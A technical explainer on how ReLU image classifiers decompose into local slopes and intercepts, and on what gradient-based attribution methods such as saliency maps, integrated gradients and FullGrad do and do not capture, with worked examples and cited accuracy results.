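# Locally constant and locally linear parts of a neural network's output, and what gradient explanations can tell us

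## A classifier as a patchwork of affine functions

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called a logit or class score, for each possible class, such as "bag" or "ankle boot". The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. A stack of layers computes the logits from the pixels. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant, a bias parameter, to each entry. All layers but the last then apply a nonlinear function to each entry. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is on when its input to ReLU is positive and off otherwise.

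Without the ReLUs the whole network would be affine, that is, a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. With them it is affine in pieces. Fix which units are on and which are off, and only multiplications by constants and additions remain, so the stack collapses into a single affine function. Near an input x, each logit therefore has the form

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x).

The vector w(x) is the input gradient, or slope, which holds the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. The product w(x)·x is the linear part of the score, and the local intercept b(x) is the constant part. The intercept is a single number, distinct from the many bias parameters from which it arises. The best-known gradient explanations show the slope, or the slope multiplied by the pixel values, and omit the constant part.

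### Replacing each ReLU with a gate

The derivation needs one substitution. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number through or blocks it. Applying ReLU to the vector z₁ of a layer's incoming numbers therefore has the same effect as multiplying z₁ by a diagonal matrix D₁, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and bias parameters c₁, c₂ and c₃. With the gates written in, its logits are

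f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃,

and multiplying out gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁c₁ + W₃D₂c₂ + c₃).

Each row of the matrix in front of x is the slope for one class. The second bracket holds the constant parts, one per class. Every term in it contains a bias, so a network without biases has no constant part anywhere.

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, prove the general case by induction over the layers. Suppose the numbers entering one layer's ReLUs are an affine function of the image. The gates multiply that function by a fixed diagonal matrix, and the next layer multiplies it by another fixed matrix and adds its own bias parameters, so the result is also affine. The proof also covers leaky ReLUs, convolutions and batch normalisation. A leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to 0, so its gate has a small slope where the ReLU's has a 0.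 A convolution is multiplication by a sparse matrix. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by statistics of the data, is affine once training is over and those statistics are fixed. For networks with smooth activation functions, the formula is only an approximation near x, though Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, consider it a reasonable one.

An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern share the same gates, and hence the same slope and constant part, and together they form a linear region. With the earlier gates fixed, the number entering any given unit is affine in x, so the condition that the unit is on (or off) confines x to one side of a flat boundary. A region is the overlap of all these half-spaces, which makes it a convex polytope, a flat-sided body without dents. Chu, Hu and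 colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, gave a proof along these lines and concluded that a piecewise linear network is equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers, each applying to one polytope. Bias parameters allow the boundaries to lie anywhere. Without them, the regions are cones that meet at the origin, as Wang, Zhou and Bilmes illustrate.

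A network with N hidden ReLUs has at most 2 to the power N patterns, but a trained network may use few of them. Chu and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to tell ankle boots from bags in 28-by-28 grey images, and found 78 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. The on/off states of later units depend heavily on those of earlier ones, which rules out most combinations. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that the number can still grow very fast in larger networks, because depth allows a network to re-use pieces of computation exponentially often. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the regions exactly is intractable even for networks with a single hidden layer, under standard assumptions in complexity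 theory. Nobody can therefore explain a large classifier by listing its pieces, but computing the one piece on which a given image lies takes little computation.

Stargalla and colleagues count six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which can give different numbers of regions for the same network. One of their examples is a small network with two hidden layers that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns, of which five fill an area of the plane and two occupy only a line or a point, but it realises only three different affine functions, because different patterns can lead to the same slope and intercept. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, use "linear region" for the set of inputs that share a pattern, and call a maximal connected set with the same derivatives a "complete linear region". Defining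 regions by pattern is convenient for gradient explanations, because the pattern can be read off a single forward pass. It is also cautious, because it guarantees a constant slope within each region without implying that the slope changes at every boundary.

### A network with two units

A network small enough to check by hand has two input coordinates, two hidden units and one logit:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1.

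At the input x = (1, 0.5) the first unit receives 0.5 and the second receives 1. Both are on, so both ReLUs disappear from the formula:

f(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1 = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5.

The slope is (1, 3). At this input, the linear part is 1·1 + 3·0.5 = 2.5 and the constant part is −1.5, so the score is 1, which matches the original formula.

Gradient×input assigns each coordinate its own term of the linear part, so here x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 1.5. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) describes such attributions as exact elements of the computation in a ReLU network, which is correct, since neither value is an estimate. However, they add up to 2.5, while the score is 1. The explanation therefore lacks what *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls completeness, the property that the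 attributions sum to the output (or to its difference from the output at some baseline input). The difference between the score and the sum is the constant part, −1.5, which a complete explanation would have to spread over the coordinates by some further rule or list separately.

The boundaries of the two units are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −0.5, which divide the plane into four regions.

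| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Slope | Constant part | Score in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (1, 3) | −1.5 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 |
| on | off | (2, 2) | −1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| off | on | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The score is continuous, but its linear and constant parts can jump at a border between regions. At the point (0.75, 0.25), on the border where the first unit switches, the score is 0. Approached from the side where the unit is on, this 0 is the sum of a linear part of 1.5 and a constant part of −1.5. Approached from the other side, it is the sum of −0.5 and 0.5. When the unit switches off, the linear part drops by 2 and the constant part rises by 2, so the score stays the same. The changes must cancel in this way at every border in every ReLU network, because each unit contributes exactly zero where it switches.

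The constant part, b(x), is thus constant only within a region, because it depends on the input through the activation pattern. In this small network, the four regions have four different intercepts, so the value of b(x) is enough to identify which units are on. In a large network, b(x) is a sum over all the bias parameters, each multiplied by the weights and gates between it and the logit. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes make this point against the intuition that a single number must hold less information than a vector of slopes.

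That information can matter for the classification. All classes share the same regions because they share the same hidden units, but each class has its own slope and intercept. The gap between two logits is therefore the gap between their linear parts plus the gap between their constant parts. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that the constant parts made up most of the difference between the two top-scoring classes in some models, including one with batch normalisation but not one with layer normalisation, a related way of rescaling. Unlike an offset that is the same for every image, the local intercept can vary with the image, because a change in the image may change the gates.

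Some methods also explain the gates. Chu and colleagues report the coefficients of the linear classifier that applies to an image, along with the coefficients of the boundaries around its polytope, which indicate why the image falls in that polytope and no other. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, 2026) uses the same geometry to generate "why" and "why not" explanations for networks that control autonomous systems. A map of the slope describes only one region and does not show the conditions that selected that region.

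### Two meanings of "locally constant"

The phrase "locally constant" could be taken to mean either that the constant part of a score dominates it or that the score hardly changes when the input changes. These are different properties, and the first does not imply the second.

At the input (1, 0.1), both units of the two-unit network are on. The linear part is 1.3 and the intercept is −1.5, so the score is −0.2. The intercept is the larger of the two in size and therefore determines the sign. How fast the score changes depends only on the slope, which is (1, 3) throughout the region. Raising x₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the score to 0.1, which makes it positive. Adding a million to the last bias parameter would leave every derivative unchanged.

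A change of coordinates makes the same point more generally. For any fixed vector c,

w·x + b = w·(x − c) + (b + w·c).

Measuring inputs from c instead of from zero changes the intercept but not the slope, so flat regions stay flat. With c = (1, 0.5), the input of the first example has a linear part of 0 and a constant part of 1, so the whole score is now in the constant part, although the function has not changed. Subtracting the average training image from every input, a routine step in image preprocessing, moves the origin from a black image to the average one. The split between the two parts therefore depends on the choice of origin, and so do the values of gradient×input.

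Conversely, if the slope is close to zero and the pixel values are bounded, then w(x)·x is also close to zero, and the constant part must make up nearly the whole score. In the region where both units are off, the slope is (0, 0), so the constant part is the entire score of 1 and a map of the gradient is blank. A large enough change to the input can still change the score. At (0, 0.75), for example, both derivatives are zero, yet raising x₂ by 1 switches the first unit on and takes the score to 2.5. In their review, Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the general problem saturation, where the derivative for a feature can be near zero although the model depends heavily on that feature.

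*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses "locally constant" in a third sense, for networks that compute their output from the gradients of a ReLU network. These gradients do not vary within a region, so the output is a step function equivalent to a decision tree. In an ordinary ReLU classifier, only the slope is constant within a region, not the output.

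### From Taylor expansion to saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave gradient explanations of classifiers their standard form in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They began with a linear model, whose score is a weight vector times the image plus a bias, so the size of each weight indicates how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, the affine function with the same value and derivatives at that image. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives. The saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. Baehrens and colleagues had published a related technique for explaining individual classifications three years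 earlier.

The expansion in their paper has an intercept, b, which the saliency map doesn't use. The map doesn't use the pixel values directly either. This was defensible for their purpose. On their second reading of the map, a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most, and the intercept has no bearing on that. The intercept does matter for explaining where the score came from. Gradient×input comes closer to explaining this, because it keeps the sign of each contribution and takes the pixel values into account. Both methods correctly describe the same affine function in the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), but the value for x₂ is three times that for x₁ in the saliency map and one and a half times under gradient×input.

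Simonyan and colleagues also tested their maps on object localisation. They treated the most salient pixels as samples of the object and the least salient ones as samples of the background, used a colour-based segmentation method to label the rest, and drew a box around the object. In the ImageNet localisation challenge of 2013, this gave an error of 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner, which had been trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. An error of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on image labels, and it is decent evidence that pixels with large gradients tend to lie on the object. A localisation score cannot show whether the classifier relied on those pixels.

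For a ReLU network the Taylor expansion is more than an approximation. Within the linear region of x it has no remainder: f(x′) = f(x) + w(x)·(x′ − x) holds exactly for every x′ in the region, and collecting the terms without x′ gives the intercept, b(x) = f(x) − w(x)·x. Beyond the region the formula guarantees nothing. The price of exactness is that the explanation moves in steps. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it, summarising earlier work on the manipulation of explanations, the prediction is piecewise linear while the attribution is piecewise constant, so that a small movement across a border can change the attribution abruptly and leave the prediction almost where it was. (Strictly, this describes the slope; gradient×input also varies with x inside a region.)

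The two-unit network does this too. At (0.8, 0.25) the score is 0.05 and the slope is (1, 3). At (0.7, 0.25) the score is still 0.05, but the first unit is off and the slope is (−1, 1). Increasing x₁ therefore raises the score according to the first explanation and lowers it according to the second. Each explanation is exact at its own point, but neither describes the step between them, where lowering x₁ by 0.1 produced no net change in the score.

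In real classifiers the slope often looks erratic. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observe that the derivatives of deep networks are in general unstable, and they distinguish instability from size, since a gradient can be large and stable or small and unstable. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes gradients of deep networks that locally resemble white noise. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) examines whether such scatter is noise or a property of the function that the network computes. In one sense it is a property of the function, because the slope of each affine piece is the function's exact derivative there, scatter included. But people who look at a saliency map usually want to know about the model's robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when the image changes by a small but finite amount. For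 any given classifier and image, the slope may describe such behaviour or only the affine piece that contains the image.

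## Computing the two parts in a trained network

Subtracting w(x)·x from the score f(x) gives the constant part only as a total, although a large network has thousands of bias parameters that may contribute to it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed how to divide the total among them. If the vector b lists all the bias parameters of a ReLU network, then

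f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b.

The first term is the linear part. The second is the constant part, now written as a sum with one entry per bias parameter. Each entry is the parameter's value times the derivative of the score with respect to that parameter. Backpropagation already computes these derivatives when it computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, so separating the constant part by bias parameter takes almost no extra computation.

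### Why the identity holds

In a ReLU network without bias parameters, multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number k also multiplies its output by k, because max(0, kz) = k·max(0, z). Multiplication by a weight matrix has the same property, so the whole network satisfies f(kx) = k·f(x). For example, making an image 10% brighter multiplies every logit by 1.1. Differentiating both sides of f(kx) = k·f(x) with respect to k at k = 1 gives ∇ₓf·x = f(x), so the linear part is the whole score.

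This is a case of Euler's identity. A function with f(kx) = kᵈ·f(x) is homogeneous of degree d, and the same differentiation gives ∇f·x = d·f(x). A ReLU network without biases has degree 1.

The biases can be included by treating each one as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so its score is the sum of gradient×input over all its inputs. The original pixels contribute ∇ₓf·x to this sum, and the extra inputs contribute the bias entries. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021) reached the same formula in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* by multiplying out the gated weight matrices.

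The two-unit network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1 has biases −1, 0.5 and 1. At (1, 0.5) both units are on, and the derivatives of f with respect to the three biases are 2, −1 and 1. Multiplying each bias by its derivative gives −2, −0.5 and 1, which add up to the constant part, −1.5.

How much of a score is "constant" depends on the layer where the decomposition starts. Grabska-Barwińska points out in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* that the score can be fully decomposed at any layer into that layer's activations times their gradients, plus the contributions of the biases in later layers. In the two-unit network, the hidden activations are 0.5 and 1 and their gradients are 2 and −1, so the activations contribute 0 in total and the last bias contributes 1. The score of 1 is therefore 0 + 1 when the decomposition starts at the hidden layer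 and 2.5 − 1.5 when it starts at the input.

### Offsets that are not bias parameters

A program that adds up only the parameters labelled "bias" will usually get the wrong total. Batch normalisation is the commonest reason. After training, it subtracts a stored average μ from each unit's value z, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned γ and adds a learned β. Rearranged, this is

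(γ/σ)·z + (β − γμ/σ),

so the effective bias is β − γμ/σ, of which only β is a bias parameter in the ordinary sense. With γ = 1, σ = 2, μ = 6 and β = 0.5, the effective bias is −2.5, and counting β alone gets even the sign wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret call such offsets implicit biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones. Once they are in the sum, the identity also covers batch-normalised networks with skip connections, as Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove by showing that both composing and adding functions preserve it.

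Smooth activation functions add another kind of offset. Near a value z, such a function σ is approximately equal to its tangent, which has slope σ′(z) and intercept σ(z) − σ′(z)·z. The intercept is zero for ReLU wherever the tangent exists, but it is generally nonzero for SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies z by the logistic function of z. At z = 1, SiLU returns 0.73 and has slope 0.93, so the intercept is −0.20. At z = 10, the intercept is only about −0.005 because SiLU is nearly straight there.

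Srinivas and Fleuret add the tangent intercepts to the list of biases, which makes the identity hold for any activation function but also makes it much less informative. In a ReLU network, the bias parameters provably account for everything the slope leaves out, whereas in a smooth network the remainder counts as bias by definition. That remainder also varies continuously with the input instead of staying fixed within a region. Mehri and colleagues agree on the mathematics but count only explicit biases as biases, so they classify SiLU and the similar function GELU as violating the identity.

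### Normalisation computed from the input itself

Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, mostly use normalisation without stored statistics. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation vector h from each of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both divisors depend on h, so neither operation is affine, even after training.

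Doubling every entry of h doubles the divisor too and leaves the normalised vector as it was. A learned gain and shift usually follow, but they act on an unchanged vector and so cannot restore the lost scale. Suppose that the rest of the network depends on h only through the norm. The score then satisfies f(kh) = f(h), which makes it homogeneous of degree 0 in h, and Euler's identity gives

∇ₕf·h = 0.

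Gradient×activation sums to zero at that layer, and the whole score falls in the constant part.

The individual gradient×activation terms can be nonzero even when their sum is zero. For example, let h = (3, 4) and let the score be 5·h₁/|h|, where |h| is the length of h. (Dividing by the length is RMSNorm up to a fixed factor.) The score is 3 and its gradient is (0.64, −0.48), so gradient×activation gives 1.92 to the first entry and −1.92 to the second. A heat map of these values would look normal, and it would show how the score responds when the direction of h changes. But the values sum to zero, so they account for none of the score of 3.

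The argument holds only if no path bypasses the norm. In many transformers, skip connections carry h past the intermediate norms, so rescaling h there does change the output. Nothing bypasses the final norm before the classifier's last layer, so the argument applies there. But a zero sum at that norm does not imply a zero sum at the pixels, because the layers between the pixels and the norm have biases and nonlinearities. If those layers were plain ReLU layers without biases, the sum at the pixels would also be zero, since rescaling the image would only rescale h. Removing the biases makes the linear part equal to the whole score in an ordinary ReLU network, but zero in a network that ends with such a norm.

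In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance of the entries, Var, to avoid division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that the sum of gradient×input before LayerNorm equals the sum after it times 1 − Var/(ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the sum before LayerNorm is about 1/100,000 of the sum after it. They call this "relevance collapse", and to fix it they treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass.

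Like division, multiplication upsets the sum. Attention multiplies one function of the input by another, because it averages patch vectors with weights that it computes from those same vectors. Mehri and colleagues prove that when two functions each satisfy the identity, the sum for their product is twice the true value. The simplest case is x², which is homogeneous of degree 2, so gradient×input gives 2x². The errors from products and quotients do not cancel in practice. Over seven large vision transformers, the average gap between the score and the sum of the attributions was 8.3 for gradient×input, and including the explicit biases raised it to 11.0. On a transformer for classifying digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sums of gradient×input were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

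### Why one map cannot hold both parts

For a ReLU network, the full gradient is exact, but it contains one number for each pixel and one for each bias. Users of explanations generally want a map with only one number per pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that such a map must lack at least one of two properties.

The first property is a weak form of completeness, which requires that some formula recover the score from the map and the input together. The second, called weak dependence, requires that within a linear region the map depend only on the region's slope and intercept, not on where in the region the input lies. A map of the slope satisfies weak dependence.

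The proof is a matter of counting. For an image with D pixel values, the map has D numbers, but the slope and intercept together have D + 1. Under weak dependence, two different affine functions must therefore share a map. Completeness would then require one formula to turn that map and x into w·x + b for one function and into w′·x + b′ for the other, at every x in the region. Affine functions that agree throughout a region are identical, so no such formula exists. (The counting takes for granted that the map changes continuously with the slope and intercept. Otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though nobody could read the resulting map.)

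Measuring the score relative to a baseline does not solve the problem in general, because the baseline and the input usually lie in regions with different intercepts. The problem does not arise if the network has no biases or if both points lie in the same region. The full gradient avoids it by using more numbers than there are pixels.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and follow the straight line from there to x. Coordinate i receives

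IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the change in that coordinate times the average slope along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives completeness from the fundamental theorem of line integrals: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). It also cautions that the required gradients may be missing in networks with ReLU or max functions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

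In a ReLU network, the integral is the average of the slopes of the regions that the line crosses, weighted by the share of the line in each, provided that the line does not run along a border. In the two-unit network, the first two thirds of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) lie in a region with slope (−1, 1), and the last third lies in the region with slope (1, 3). The average slope is (−1/3, 5/3), so the attributions are −0.33 for x₁ and 0.83 for x₂. Their sum is 0.5, the difference between the scores at the two ends. At (4, 2), the attribution of x₁ is positive, 2.67, even though this point is in the same region as (1, 0.5) and has the same local affine function.

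Srinivas and Fleuret make this objection with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both coordinates are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 elsewhere. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the following attributions:

| Input | Local slope | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 10 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

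All three inputs lie in the region where the score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the ranking of the coordinates reverses between the first input and the last. Srinivas and Fleuret call the results at (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) counter-intuitive, but they are so only if one expects integrated gradients to measure local sensitivity. Changes in x₂ accounted for more of the rise in the score between the baseline and (1.5, 1.5) than changes in x₁ did, and integrated gradients correctly reflects this.

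Another of their examples shows how a baseline can help. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, where its value is 1. The full gradient assigns the whole 1 to the output bias and nothing to x. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns the whole 1 to x, because the function's value rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 2.

The straight line is also a convention. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions along any path from the baseline to the input are complete. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives an extreme example, the function x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The score is 0 at both ends, and the straight line gives both coordinates an attribution of 0. A path through (0, 1) and then (1, 1) gives them 1 and −1. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral, which adds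 error. Mehri and colleagues measured an average completeness error of 6.2 on their seven transformers when they used 50 steps.

### Spreading the constant part over the pixels

One can keep the local slope and distribute the constant part over the pixels by a separate rule, instead of averaging slopes along a path.

Srinivas and Fleuret do this for convolutional networks with a map called FullGrad. Each channel of a convolution applies the same weights and bias at every position of the image, so its bias entries form a small picture. The entry at each position is the bias times the derivative of the score with respect to the number entering the unit there. FullGrad takes the absolute values in each picture, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the picture to the size of the image. It then adds up the pictures from all channels and layers, together with a gradient×input map processed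 the same way.

Without the processing, everything would sum to the exact score, apart from biases in fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. Taking absolute values breaks this equality because it counts evidence against a class as evidence for it, and rescaling breaks it by giving a channel that contributes almost nothing the same range as one that dominates the score. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore describe FullGrad as an approximate summary of the full gradient. Grabska-Barwińska adds that deeper layers usually have more channels and coarser pictures, so summing over channels gives the coarse pictures extra weight.

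Bias backpropagation, the method of Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, preserves the total. It works backwards from the logit, and at each layer every unit holds some amount of bias to pass on:

1. The logit starts with its own bias parameter.
2. Each unit divides the amount it holds among its inputs, in shares that add up to 1.
3. Each unit in the layer below adds up the shares it receives and adds the contribution of its own bias to the score.
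4. The last two steps repeat until the amounts reach the pixels, where they sum to the constant part.

The shares come from an allocation rule, for which Wang, Zhou and Bilmes propose three options. The first treats a bias as compensation for the other terms entering the unit. If the bias is negative, the positive terms were presumably too large, so the inputs with the largest positive terms receive the largest shares. If it is positive, the inputs with the most negative terms do. In symbols, let tᵩ be the term that input q contributes to a unit with bias β. The share of input q is proportional to

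exp(−sign(β)·tᵩ/T),

and inputs with a term of exactly zero receive nothing. The temperature T controls how unequal the shares are, and the experiments used T = 1. The other two options favour inputs according to their contribution to the linear part.

In the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), the logit's bias is 1, and the terms from the hidden units are 1 and −1. The first unit receives 0.12 of this bias and the second 0.88. Adding their own contributions of −2 and −0.5 leaves them with −1.88 and 0.38. Applying the rule again to each unit gives x₁ a total of −1.10 and x₂ a total of −0.40, which add up to −1.5 as required. If T is very large, all shares are equal and each coordinate receives −0.75. Adding gradient×input to either result gives an explanation that accounts for the full score of 1:

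| Explanation at (1, 0.5) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Gradient×input plus bias backpropagation, T = 1 | −0.10 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Gradient×input plus bias backpropagation, very large T | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last two rows are equally complete, but x₁ counts for the class in one and against it in the other. The network does not determine which is right, because the function fixes the constant part at −1.5 and any two numbers with that sum would satisfy completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every attribution method depends on assumptions. Here the assumption is the allocation rule, and in integrated gradients it is the baseline and the path.

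Even the entries for individual biases are partly arbitrary, because different parameters can produce the same function. The network ReLU(x + 100) − 100 returns x for every x above −100, so its constant part is zero there, but its two bias entries are 100 and −100. These entries can cancel in a method that preserves signs, but not in FullGrad, which takes absolute values first.

### Whether bias attributions improve the maps

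More than one map can satisfy completeness, so Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad by removing pixels. The usual test blacks out the most salient pixels and measures how much the score changes. On VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, several methods did no better than a random choice of pixels, because scattered black pixels create sharp edges that disrupt the network's output wherever they are. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore blacked out the least salient pixels, which should change the score little if the map is good. On ImageNet photographs and a batch-normalised VGG-16, FullGrad changed the score less than plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which uses the last convolutional layer).

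In their second test, remove-and-retrain, Srinivas and Fleuret delete the most salient pixels from every image in the dataset and train a new classifier on what is left. If the saliency map highlights useful pixels, the new classifier should be less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, deleting the pixels that FullGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy the most. They acknowledge that the retrained network may use cues that the original did not use, including the positions of the missing pixels.

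The results also depend on how the attributions are processed. Another test removes pixels from a handwritten 8 to turn it into a 3, so the sign of each attribution matters. The standard version of FullGrad did poorly on this test. A version without absolute values and rescaling did much better, but it did worse on the two main tests. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes report that bias backpropagation, which keeps the signs, performed about as well as integrated gradients in a similar digit-flipping test. They also found that 55 to 59% of the top tenth of pixels in their ImageNet bias maps were not among those selected using the gradient map, which they present as evidence that the maps are complementary. But if the gradient selection also covered a tenth of the pixels, two unrelated maps would differ on about 90% of these pixels, so the bias maps would repeat much of what the gradient shows.

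These tests don't separate the value of the biases from the value of using many layers at once, but an experiment by Grabska-Barwińska does. For each layer of VGG-16, she made one map from the bias entries and another from the hidden activities (activation times gradient). She then removed pixels, starting with the least important, until the predicted class changed, and compared the amount removed with the amount for a map from a different image. This comparison controls for the damage that any pattern of that texture would do. The activity maps did better than the bias maps in every layer, with p-values from below 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻¹³⁰. Adding up the activity maps of the top three layers was enough to beat FullGrad, and including gradient×input made the combined map worse. She attributes FullGrad's success to its use of many layers, not to the exact decomposition.

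The comparison is limited because her version of FullGrad combined the biases by layer instead of by channel, and her VGG-16 had no batch normalisation and therefore lacked the large implicit biases of the network that Srinivas and Fleuret tested. Setting every bias in her VGG-16 to zero lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so one would expect its bias maps to show little.

She also experimented on ResNet-50, which does use batch normalisation. She gradually reduced all its biases to zero, including the averages stored for batch normalisation, while training it to reproduce its original outputs. It kept over 99% of its performance. For one photograph of a gazelle, the activity attributions in many layers of the original network summed to negative values, although the class score was 18.3. In the version without biases, the attributions in every layer summed to exactly the class score, 20.2.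 Signed maps from most of the hidden layers became more accurate, but the best maps, which came from the top two layers, did not improve. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

Mehri and colleagues found a similar result on a vision transformer. Their best map combines bias entries with activity attributions from every layer, with gradients modified so that these terms sum exactly to the network's output. Leaving out the bias entries lowered the map's results on five measures by 0.2 to 0.4%, whereas leaving LayerNorm uncorrected lowered them by 9 to 34%. The evidence therefore favours Grabska-Barwińska on the narrow question of which maps rank image regions best. A map can rank regions well even if its terms do not sum to the output, so these tests do not measure how much of the output the constant part supplies.

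## How much of a prediction each part carries

A simple way to compare the two parts is to classify images using only one of them. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes did this in 2019 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothing in 10 classes. For each test image, they computed the linear part w(x)·x and the constant part b(x) for every class, then predicted the class where the chosen part was highest. They also trained separate networks without bias parameters.

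| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with biases, whole score | 90.9 | 66.8 | 94.7 |
| Same network, linear part only | 71.5 | 40.3 | 76.1 |
| Same network, constant part only | 62.2 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| Separate network trained without biases | 87.0 | 62.8 | 94.1 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% of the time with a hundred, so the constant part alone contains a good deal of information about the class, especially on CIFAR-100. The linear part alone did better on all three datasets but fell at least 18 percentage points short of the whole network.

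These accuracies measure how often each part alone is right, not its share of the prediction. On CIFAR-10 they add up to more than 100%, so each part alone must have been right on at least a third of the images. If both parts rank the same class first, so does their sum, but the sum can also be right when neither part is. Suppose the linear parts for three classes are 2, 3 and 0 and the constant parts are 2, 0 and 3. The scores are then 4, 3 and 3, and the first class wins although neither part ranks it first.

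The balance varies greatly from one network to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, ran the same test on a wider range of convolutional networks, from LeNet5, a small early design, to the much deeper ResNets. A selection of their results, including some on the handwritten digits of MNIST:

| Network and dataset | Whole score (%) | Linear part only (%) | Constant part only (%) |
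|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 99.2 | 99.3 | 16.0 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 36.7 | 33.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 37.8 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 25.0 | 86.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.1 | 15.8 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7 | 5.6 | 58.9 |

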